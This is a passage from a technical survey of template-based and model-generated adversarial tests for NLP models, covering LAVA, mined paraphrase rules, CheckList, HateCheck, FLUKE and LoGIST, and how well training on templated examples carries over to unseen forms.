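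If a failure began as an edit to a known question, a program can check whether LAVA could have produced it. Every sentence in the edited context must either appear in the original or be a new rule that derives one of the original facts from others, and the numbers of deletions and substitutions must be within the limits. A question written from scratch has no original to compare it with, so people have to judge whether any template could produce the feature that caused the failure.

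A sample of 100 outside failures can be informative. If 12 of them lie in the reachable set, the set probably covers between 7% and 20% of failures from that source. That range is wide, but the tester can still conclude that most of those failures need new templates rather than a better search.

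## Widening the set with mined rules and language models

Template authors can write only the edits they think of, and a model's developers have often thought of the same ones. To find others, a tester can have a program search for edits that fool the model being tested, or have a language model write them. Both methods find failures that hand-written templates miss, but they also produce more tests whose expected answers are wrong.

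### Mining rules from paraphrases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, start with free paraphrases and end up with something close to a template. Their method has five steps:

1. **Search for paraphrases.** A translation system turns a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English in many different ways. The program tries the results on the victim until one changes a correct answer. One model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to "What colour is the tray?"
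2. **Extract rules.** The program finds the smallest stretch of text that changed. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the rule is What → Which. It also proposes narrower versions that include a neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as What NOUN → Which NOUN.
3. **Filter.** The program keeps a rule only if it expects at least 90% of the rewritten sentences to keep their meaning. What → Which fails because it produces sentences like "Which is he doing?", but What NOUN → Which NOUN survives.
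4. **Select.** The program picks a small set of rules that together fool the victim on as many sentences as possible. Finding the best set is too slow, so it repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most. This reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score.
5. **Review.** A person rejects the rules that change the meaning.

The first and third steps need a score for how well a paraphrase x′ preserves a sentence x:

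> S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x and back gives x′. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread among them, so the raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. Dividing by the probability of getting x itself back corrects for this. The cut-off for this ratio was set at 0.0008, based on crowdworkers' judgments.

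To test the method, 26 people with graduate-level training wrote up to ten rules for each of two models, one that answers questions about images and one that classifies film reviews. They then reviewed 20 mined rules for each model, and the test compared at most ten of those they accepted with the rules they had written.

| | Image questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions changed by the experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
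| Correct predictions changed by the accepted mined rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct predictions changed by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Time spent writing rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Time spent reviewing mined rules | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Mined rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

The mined rules caused three to five times as many model errors and took less of the experts' time. But the experts rejected more than half of the image-question rules that had passed the 90% filter, so the automatic score cannot replace expert review.

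Whether a rule is valid also depends on the task. One widely accepted rule for film reviews replaces "is" with "was", which changes the tense but not the reviewer's opinion. In a question about who is president, the same rule could change the correct answer.

Mined rules mostly add small edits. The automatic paraphrases of image questions differed from the originals by 6.2 characters on average, compared with 18.1 for paraphrases by crowdworkers, who also restructured sentences, such as by changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" Like any set that contains only answer-preserving edits, mined rules can't test whether a model changes its answer when it should. They are fully reproducible, though, because they are as deterministic as hand-written rules.

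### Rules against paraphrases in fact verification

In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) compared hand-written rules, mined rules and paraphrases on a single task. The systems they attacked search Wikipedia for evidence and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

The 61 hand-written rules match common claim patterns. One rule turns "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X", which keeps the label. Another turns it into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y", which reverses the label. The mined rules come from Ribeiro and colleagues' method. For the paraphrases, a program swaps in WordNet synonyms, then translates the claim into another language and back.

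To compare the attacks, Thorne and colleagues define *potency*:

> potency = share of correct instances × average error rate of the systems

An instance is correct if it is grammatical, has the right label and meets the task's guidelines. The researchers checked about 100 instances from each method to estimate the share that were correct. The error rates are averages over six systems, and an answer without the right evidence usually counts as an error.

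| Method | Error rate | Correct instances | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unedited claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Rules mined from all the development data | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Rules mined from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Rules mined from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Paraphrases | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The paraphrases caused the most errors but ranked last on this measure because two thirds of them were bad tests. The mined rules also ranked below the unchanged claims.

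This is a harsh test of the mined rules, because Thorne and colleagues describe no human review of the rules they mined for this task. A reviewer could have caught common faults such as replacing "a" with "the" and deleting "only". The hand-written rules also had the advantage of being able to negate claims, and negation hurt most systems more than rewrites that kept the label.

Potency can also mislead, because multiplying the two averages assumes that systems err equally often on correct and incorrect instances. A system that classifies a mislabelled claim correctly is marked wrong, so the error rates may differ. Without that assumption, the share of instances that are both correct and misjudged could be 53% to 63% for the hand-written rules, 20% to 58% for the best mined rules and 0% to 34% for the paraphrases. The hand-written rules still beat the paraphrases, but their lead over the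 mined rules is less certain. An earlier definition in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) avoids this problem by counting errors only on instances that pass the check.

Faults in hand-written rules are also easier to repair. Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 claims produced by an earlier set of 65 rules and rejected 30. In 21 of the 30, a rule had used "it" for a person. Fixing that fault would have raised the acceptance rate from 90% to 97%, the same as for unedited claims. The paraphrases had more varied faults, such as using a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

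Mining can be expensive, too. It took over two months on the full development set of 9,999 claims and about a day on 1,000.

### Templates with slots

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a language model more sparingly, to suggest single words. In their tool, CheckList, the tester writes a sentence with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and lists words for each slot. The program then generates every combination, including "I didn't love the food". (A template in this sense creates a test from scratch, although CheckList can also edit existing texts.)

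To find more words, the tester blanks one out, as in "I really ___ the flight", and uses RoBERTa to fill the gap, which gives "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". All four fit the sentence, but the tester sorts them by hand because including "regret" in a list of positive verbs would produce a mislabeled sentence.

Slots vary the vocabulary, but the author still determines the sentence structure. Slots also weaken the grammatical guarantee a little, because words that fit one sentence may not fit another. For example, "customer service" works after "the", but the published tests also include "It isn't a lousy customer service."

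Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study that suggests where the extra coverage comes from. They gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six got no guidance, six got a list of capabilities to test, such as negation and the order of events, and six got that list plus the slots and word suggestions.

| Help | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth investigating |
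|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List, slots and word suggestions | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Slots and suggestions gave each test about 40 times as many examples but added only 0.7 bugs per person, which could easily be chance with six people in each group. A tester who wants to widen a template set should therefore add the missing kinds of edit before adding more examples.

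### Tests written by a language model

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) organises its tests in a similar way. The researchers used earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to identify 29 functions that a hate speech detector should perform, and wrote test cases for each. Many of the cases come from short templates with a slot for the target group, so they use the same simple sentences for every group.

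*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new messages for 24 of these functions. A second model, trained on natural language inference, then checked each message. One function covers harmless statements that negate a hateful one, such as "no member of this group deserves to die." For this function, the second model first checked whether the message contained a negation. If it did, a program removed the negating word, and the message passed only if the model then classified the remaining text as hateful.

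The checks removed about a fifth of the messages, leaving 4,731. Jin and colleagues compared these with HateCheck on two automatic measures, self-BLEU and perplexity. Self-BLEU measures how much of each text's wording recurs elsewhere in the set, so lower scores mean more variety. For sequences of up to four words, the new messages scored 0.594, compared with 0.761 for HateCheck. Their perplexity was also lower, at 21.5 compared with 67.5, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a sign of more natural writing.

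The gain in variety is convincing, since templates reuse the same wording by design. The perplexity result is weaker evidence because the score comes from GPT-2, and language models tend to assign low perplexity to each other's text. The human raters judged whether messages were hateful and fitted their function, but did not rate naturalness.

Crowdworkers rated a sample of the messages and agreed with the intended label for 92.7% of those that passed the checks, compared with 91.5% before filtering. An expert judged that 88.6% fitted the intended function, up from 83.3%. The automatic checks helped, but they left roughly one label in 14 wrong. One published example calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled "non-hateful" because GPT-3.5 wrote it for a function about groups without protected status, such as professions.

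The new messages exposed different failures. The detector HateBERT did worse on GPT-3.5's messages for 10 of the 13 hateful functions, by about 30 points in some cases. These messages often expressed hate without the slurs or swearing that HateBERT seems to rely on. But of the 11 harmless functions, HateBERT did worse on the original HateCheck messages for seven and on GPT-3.5's for only three. Replacing the old tests with the new ones would have hidden some weaknesses.

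Generated tests are also harder to reproduce. Jin and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had already scheduled for withdrawal. Other researchers can reuse the saved messages, but they cannot rerun the procedure for a new target group.

### Model-written edits in linguistic categories

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had GPT-4o edit existing test questions instead of writing new ones. Each prompt asks for one small change of a specified kind. The 17 kinds fall into seven categories:

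| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthography | Spelling, capitals, punctuation | "beautiful" → "beautifull" |
| Morphology | Derived and compound words | "new" → "brand-new" |
| Syntax | Passive voice, swapped roles, added conjunctions | "Bob sued Bill" → "Bill sued Bob" |
| Semantics | Word choice, negation | "afraid" → "not unafraid" |
| Discourse | Linking words, expressions of attitude | "turns her down" → "coldly turns her down" |
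| Language varieties | Casual style, Singaporean English | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" |
| Bias | Old-fashioned words, names from other regions, length | "Anna" → "Dongxin" |

A program discarded edits that changed more of the text than expected. For the four classification tasks, people then checked that each remaining edit was fluent and of the intended type. For most types, 70–90% passed. Next, annotators chose the correct answer to each edited question without seeing the original answer, and the researchers dropped questions that had become ambiguous. For two further tasks, the researchers skipped the check for fluency and type, and they themselves reviewed the answers.

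FLUKE measures instability, the share of questions where the edit changes whether the model answers correctly. Each cell in the table is an average across the tested models on about 100 questions. The tasks are finding names in a text, working out who a pronoun refers to, solving school maths problems and following instructions.

| Edit | Names | Pronouns | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
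| Spelling | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Capitals | 11.5% | 7.6% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| Names from other regions | 25.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| Passive voice | 7.7% | 26.2% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Negation | 7.4% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |

No single edit was the most revealing on every task, so a template set that works well for one task may work poorly for another. Negation caused far more trouble than misspelling on every task except the names task, where capitals matter. Otmakhova and colleagues found the same with three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the maths problems. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters cut instability from 10% to 2% for misspelling, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

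Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. GPT-5, the most recent model in the study, had the lowest average instability on maths and pronouns, but its 23% instability on negated instructions was typical. DeepSeek R1 was the least stable model on names.

Instability counts improvements as well as new errors. In the names task, most of the changes caused by regional names were improvements, so the 25.8% does not mean that models struggled with unfamiliar names. A model whose answers vary from run to run would also show some instability even without edits. The tester can estimate this variation by running the unedited questions twice, a check that matters most for the smaller figures in the table.

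Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the edits and also tested it on them. They found no clear relationship between how well it produced a given type of edit and how well it handled that type.

Many of these edits don't need a language model. A short program can change capitals or swap letters, and it will do it the same way every time. Language models are more useful for dialect, idioms and casual style, where nobody could write a rule for every sentence.

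### Free rewriting with a fluency score

The least constrained methods let a model rewrite any part of the text. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, developed an early version that tries to keep the result readable. The program repeatedly hides about three consecutive words and has BERT suggest replacements. It then scores the new sentence, with penalties for three things:

- higher perplexity than the original;
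- a similarity of meaning below 0.95, as measured by another model;
- a correct answer from the victim.

The program keeps any change that improves the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d), so that it can find edits that help only in combination. Every ten steps, it also undoes any edits the attack doesn't need.

On a news classification dataset, R&R fooled a BERT classifier in 54.1% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for TextFooler under the same similarity requirement. Human raters gave R&R's sentences 3.87 out of 5 for fluency and TextFooler's 3.58.

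Label preservation did not improve as reliably. Raters scored from 0 to 1 how well each rewritten text still fitted its original label. R&R's averages ranged from 0.99 on news to 0.76 on hate speech, and on film reviews it scored lower than TextFooler (0.85 against 0.92). None of the three penalties measures whether the original label is still right. In one published attack on the news classifier, changing "private lab" to "bio testing company" changes the prediction from technology to business. The edit makes the story sound more like business news, so the new prediction is not clearly a mistake.

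### From single failures to new templates

A tester can use a language model's wider range of edits and still end up with deterministic templates. The RuleTakers task is a good place to try this, because LAVA's templates cannot produce some of the failures that Gaskell and colleagues noticed there, such as those on rules about "someone". The procedure combines parts of the methods above, and errors can enter at every step:

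1. **Propose an edit.** The tester asks a language model to change the conclusion of one rule. It turns "If someone is happy then they like John" into "If someone is happy then Anne likes John." It may also alter other sentences, so a program should compare the two texts and reject any extra changes. The model may also keep proposing the same few edits, so the tester should name the gap to fill.
2. **Recover the logical form.** A parser translates the new rule into logic. In a controlled language, it can reject any sentence outside the grammar. In ordinary English, it can misread a sentence. Translating the logic back into English and comparing the two versions catches some of these errors.
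3. **Compute the answer.** Suppose Bob is the only happy person, nothing else in the context says who likes John, and the query is "Bob likes John". The edit changes the answer from true to false. The answer will still be wrong if the solver's convention differs from the task's. Without a logical form, a person should answer the edited question without seeing the original answer, as FLUKE's annotators did.
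4. **Recheck the failures.** Wrong recorded answers are more common among the failures than in the test as a whole. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong and the victim answers 95% of all true-or-false questions correctly, about half of the recorded failures are false. People should therefore spend their time on the failures.
5. **Write the template.** If the same edit keeps fooling the victim, the author turns it into a rule: replace "they" in the conclusion with a name from the context, and change "like" to "likes". A rule based on a few examples can be too broad, as What → Which was, so the author should apply it to a few hundred texts and check that each output parses as intended.
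6. **Measure it on new questions.** The failures that suggested the template say little about its success rate, because the tester noticed them only because they fooled the victim.

After the last step, the test no longer depends on the language model that suggested the template. Another tester can apply the template to a different victim model years later, even if the language model is no longer available.

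## Training on templated examples and testing on unseen forms

Once a template has exposed a weakness in a model, a developer can use that template to generate thousands of examples with correct answers and train the model on them. The model's score on new examples from the template will usually rise, but the model may have learned only how to answer texts that look like the template's output. Testing whether it has learned the skill requires examples that the template could not have produced.

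### LAVA's training results

Gaskell and colleagues trained each victim on the original RuleTakers data, trained a selector to attack it, and then continued training the victim on both the original and attacked texts. The table shows accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Victim | Attacked texts | Original texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4% → 96.9% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9% → 94.9% | 97.9% → 98.6% |
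| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5% → 85.4% | 75.7% → 89.1% |

The attacked texts include LAVA's failed attempts, which is why RoBERTa-large starts at 71.4%, or 100% minus LAVA's success rate of 28.6%. Its accuracy on these texts rose by 25.5 percentage points. (The paper lists this as 35.7%, which is the relative change.)

DistilRoBERTa's 13.4-point gain on the original texts is the best sign of a wider benefit, because those texts contain none of LAVA's edits. But Gaskell and colleagues report no control in which a victim model gets the same amount of extra training on new questions from the original generator. DistilRoBERTa still got a quarter of the original questions wrong, so more ordinary questions might have helped it just as much.

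They also report no fresh attack on the retrained victims. In adversarial training as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, each round of examples targets the model in its current state. With templates, the goal is to find the model parameters θ that minimise

> the average over all questions x of the highest loss(θ, x′) for any x′ in R(x, T)

where R(x, T) is the reachable set and the loss uses the recomputed answer. LAVA completes only one round. Its selector learned the weaknesses of the old victim, and the test shows that the new victim has mostly lost them. A selector trained against the new victim might find others, just as training on HotFlip attacks left most of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' film-review model in place.

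Gaskell and colleagues didn't leave a template out of training either. The victim model trained on all three kinds of edit, so it could have learned to recognise their traces, such as a rule that names several people. If the correct answer to most questions with such rules is "false", as in the attack on Dave, the model could score well by answering "false" whenever a rule names several people. The paper doesn't give the balance of answers among the attacked texts, so it's unclear how much this shortcut would help.

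### What earlier studies held out

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, showed how much test results depend on what the tester holds out of training. They gave a BERT model for natural language inference extra training on templated examples about numbers. In one example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years must also have lasted more than 2. The model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to nearly perfect after 100,000 examples, even though the test sentences came from different templates.

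The training and test numbers, however, all came from the same range, 2 to 999. In a second experiment, Rozen and colleagues kept the templates the same and changed the numbers. A model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 stayed below 70% accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training examples. They suspect the model had mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare.

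Another set of templates turned sentences like "They lent Italy some land" into "They lent some land to Italy". The model did well on verbs that were not in its training data, but a model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, held out whole kinds of behaviour. They used the CheckList tests, most of them built from templates, for three tasks. They trained BERT models first on ordinary data and then on a mix of ordinary data and CheckList tests. The scores below, out of 100, combine the pass rate on the tests with performance on ordinary data.

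| | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the tests | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Training on every behaviour | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| Training without the tested behaviour | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Training without its whole category | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

The second row, which uses new examples of familiar behaviours, suggests that training worked about equally well on all three tasks. The third row shows otherwise. One way to express the difference is the share of the gain that survives when the tested form is missing from training:

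> share transferred = (score with the form held out − score before) / (score with the form included − score before)

For a single held-out behaviour, this is 82% for sentiment, 23% for duplicate questions and 3% for reading comprehension. When the whole category was held out, training made the reading comprehension score worse.

Similar-looking templates can also interfere with each other. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but they stop being duplicates if "lying to" replaces "dating". A model that trains on only one of these patterns tends to apply that pattern's label to the other.

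The ordinary data in the training mixture also mattered. When the final stage of training used only the tests, a reading comprehension model's share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some tests require the same answer before and after an edit, and some models had learned to pass these perfectly by giving a useless answer, such as the first word of the passage, to any question that resembled them. LAVA's retraining included the original data, and its victim models' accuracy on that data did not fall.

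### When training does transfer

Training on a single template can sometimes help a model with patterns the template doesn't cover. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to correct BERT's tendency to predict that a sentence entails any other sentence made of the same words, such as "Anne saw Bob" entailing "Bob saw Anne". They added up to 1,215 examples with subject and object swapped to a training set of 297,000. Accuracy on test pairs where this tendency gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on ordinary data did not change.

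Accuracy also improved on constructions that the template never produced, rising from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses, for example. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT could already represent word order and learned from the examples to use this ability. Passive sentences were an exception, with accuracy of 13% after training on swaps and only 1% after training on passives. Training on swaps also made BERT less accurate on pairs where its earlier heuristic had given the right answer.

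The training method also matters. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on maths problems generated from templates, then tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. They trained one version of each model to imitate worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

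| Model and training | Templated maths | HotpotQA (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, imitation | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

For the smaller model, imitation was better on the templated problems and reinforcement learning was better on the real ones, so a tester who looked only at templated maths would have picked the worse method for real problems. Kabra and colleagues attribute the transfer to a general skill of combining pieces of information. This explanation is convincing for the smaller model, but less so for the larger one. In a control experiment that rewarded only correct answer formatting, the larger model's HotpotQA score rose to 0.64, while the smaller model reached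 just 0.38.

### LoGIST: keeping the logic and changing the form

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* tests whether models can handle logical forms that were missing from their training, and presents a training method called LoGIST. Its problems consist of facts, rules and a statement that is true, false or uncertain. Three templates rewrite the rules without changing their meaning. Applied to "If Anne is kind or young, then she is nice", they would give roughly this:

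| Rewrite | Result | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | It is not the case that Anne is kind or young, or she is nice. | ¬(k ∨ y) ∨ n |
| Double negation | If it is not the case that Anne fails to be either kind or young, then she is nice. | ¬¬(k ∨ y) → n |
| De Morgan | If Anne does not both fail to be kind and fail to be young, then she is nice. | ¬(¬k ∧ ¬y) → n |

The researchers first tested three existing models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. On a mixed version, which used a randomly chosen rewrite at each reasoning step, accuracy fell by up to 20 points, and 21.1% to 37.5% of the answers changed. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

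Run-to-run variation accounts for some of these changes. For each model, the share of answers that changed was about 20 percentage points higher with the rewrites than in a second run on the original questions. Only 2.6% of Qwen's answers changed in that second run. But if convoluted wording makes an answer less certain, that answer may well vary more between runs, so a second run on the rewritten questions would have been a better comparison.

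They also argue that the rewritten problems are not simply harder. Between the mixed version and the one with only material implication, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They reason that greater difficulty would produce mainly new errors. But both versions are convoluted, and a model that was guessing on both would show the same symmetry. The material implication sentences are also ambiguous in English. A reader could take "It is not the case that" to cover the whole sentence about Anne, which would mean she is not kind, not young and not nice.

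None of the three models is current, and results on other problems suggest that the rewrites alone are not the main obstacle. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 mostly short questions, each written in five versions. Seven model configurations handled De Morgan rewrites correctly in 96–100% of cases and double negation in 85–98%. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions, and o4-mini did so for 96.9%. Much of the difficulty in the LoGIST experiments may therefore come from having to work through several awkward rules in a row.

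LoGIST gives the model a second input that does not depend on the wording:

1. A program turns the problem's logical form into a *decision diagram*, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". For the rule about Anne, the chart asks whether she is kind and, if not, whether she is young. If both answers are no, the rule holds. Otherwise it holds only if she is nice. With a fixed order of questions, all equivalent rules produce the same chart.
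2. A small network, the encoder, converts the diagram into a vector. Its training pulls the vectors of diagrams with the same structure together and pushes those of different diagrams apart.
3. Extra layers let the language model draw on this vector while it reads the text. They slow the model down by about 2%.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems with ordinary if-then rules and tested it on 900 new problems and their rewrites. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods. FOLIO is a set of logic problems written by human experts.

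| Training | If-then rules | Mixed rewrites | Answers changed | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68.3% | 63.5% | 19.0% | – |
| Imitation with LoGIST | 69.3% | 65.1% | 15.8% | – |
| PPO | 71.0% | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% |
| PPO with LoGIST | 70.8% | 64.2% | 13.9% | 64.5% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 62.7% | 37.1% | 62.1% |
| GRPO with LoGIST | 73.0% | 66.8% | 16.6% | 65.0% |

With reinforcement learning, LoGIST cut the share of changed answers by more than half. Accuracy on the unseen forms rose by only 2 to 4 points, and most of the gap between familiar and unseen forms remained. With GRPO, for example, the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 6.2.

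The way LoGIST works makes the difference between these two results less surprising. All versions of a problem come with the same vector, so a model that relied on it heavily would give them all the same answer, right or wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the language model learned to recognise equivalent sentences. But the vector does seem useful for supplying the logic. When the researchers put the diagram into the prompt as text instead, the imitation-trained model's accuracy on the mixed version barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.9%, and it changed slightly more of its answers.

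LoGIST also needs a logical form for every question it answers. When Llama itself translated the English into logic, only 73.6% of its translations of the mixed problems had the right structure. Even so, accuracy with GRPO fell only from 66.8% to 65.6%, which is still above the 62.7% without LoGIST.

The FOLIO results are encouraging, but they do not show that training on templates carries over to human writing. Although the encoder trained only on templated problems, the language model trained on FOLIO's own training set before the test.

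### A protocol for training on templates

Someone who wants to repair a model with templated examples can build these lessons into the experiment from the start:

1. Split the data by template as well as by example. With LAVA's templates, one victim would train on texts with flipped queries and deleted sentences, then face texts edited only by substitution. Two more victims would each leave out one of the other templates. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) applies this kind of rotation to a model that explains the output of verification software. Each category of output had four templates. The model's explanations were sound 90.0% of the time when training and test shared templates, and 82.4% of the time on the template left out.

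2. Hold out more than the wording. Four phrasings of one idea still share the idea. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead splits its data by underlying pattern, such as a player who usually wins but loses one match. Rozen and colleagues' results are a reason to hold out numbers and sentence structures too, each in a separate test, so that the tester can see which one causes a drop.

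3. Train a control model for just as long on ordinary data. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, included such a control when they trained four models on varied phrasings of instructions, and the varied phrasings still came out ahead. They also tested a method that penalises a model for responding differently to equivalent prompts. On familiar tasks, it made the two Llama models' responses more alike than any other method did. On new tasks, this advantage disappeared.

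4. Attack the retrained model again. The selector should train from scratch against the new model, with the same limits on edits and the same number of attempts. RoBERTa-large now fails on only 3.1% of the old attacked texts. If a new selector succeeded far more often than that, much of the repair would be specific to the old attacks. Random selection is a cheap first check because it doesn't adapt to any victim, and its 10.4% success rate against the original RoBERTa-large gives a baseline.

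5. Test on text that people wrote, without training on any of it. For RuleTakers, the obvious choice is ParaRules, where Clark and colleagues' model scored 66.6% after training only on artificial wording. The tester should compare the retrained model with the control from step 3 on the same questions. If the retrained model does better on held-out templates but no better on ParaRules, it may have learned some logic and still be misreading the sentences.
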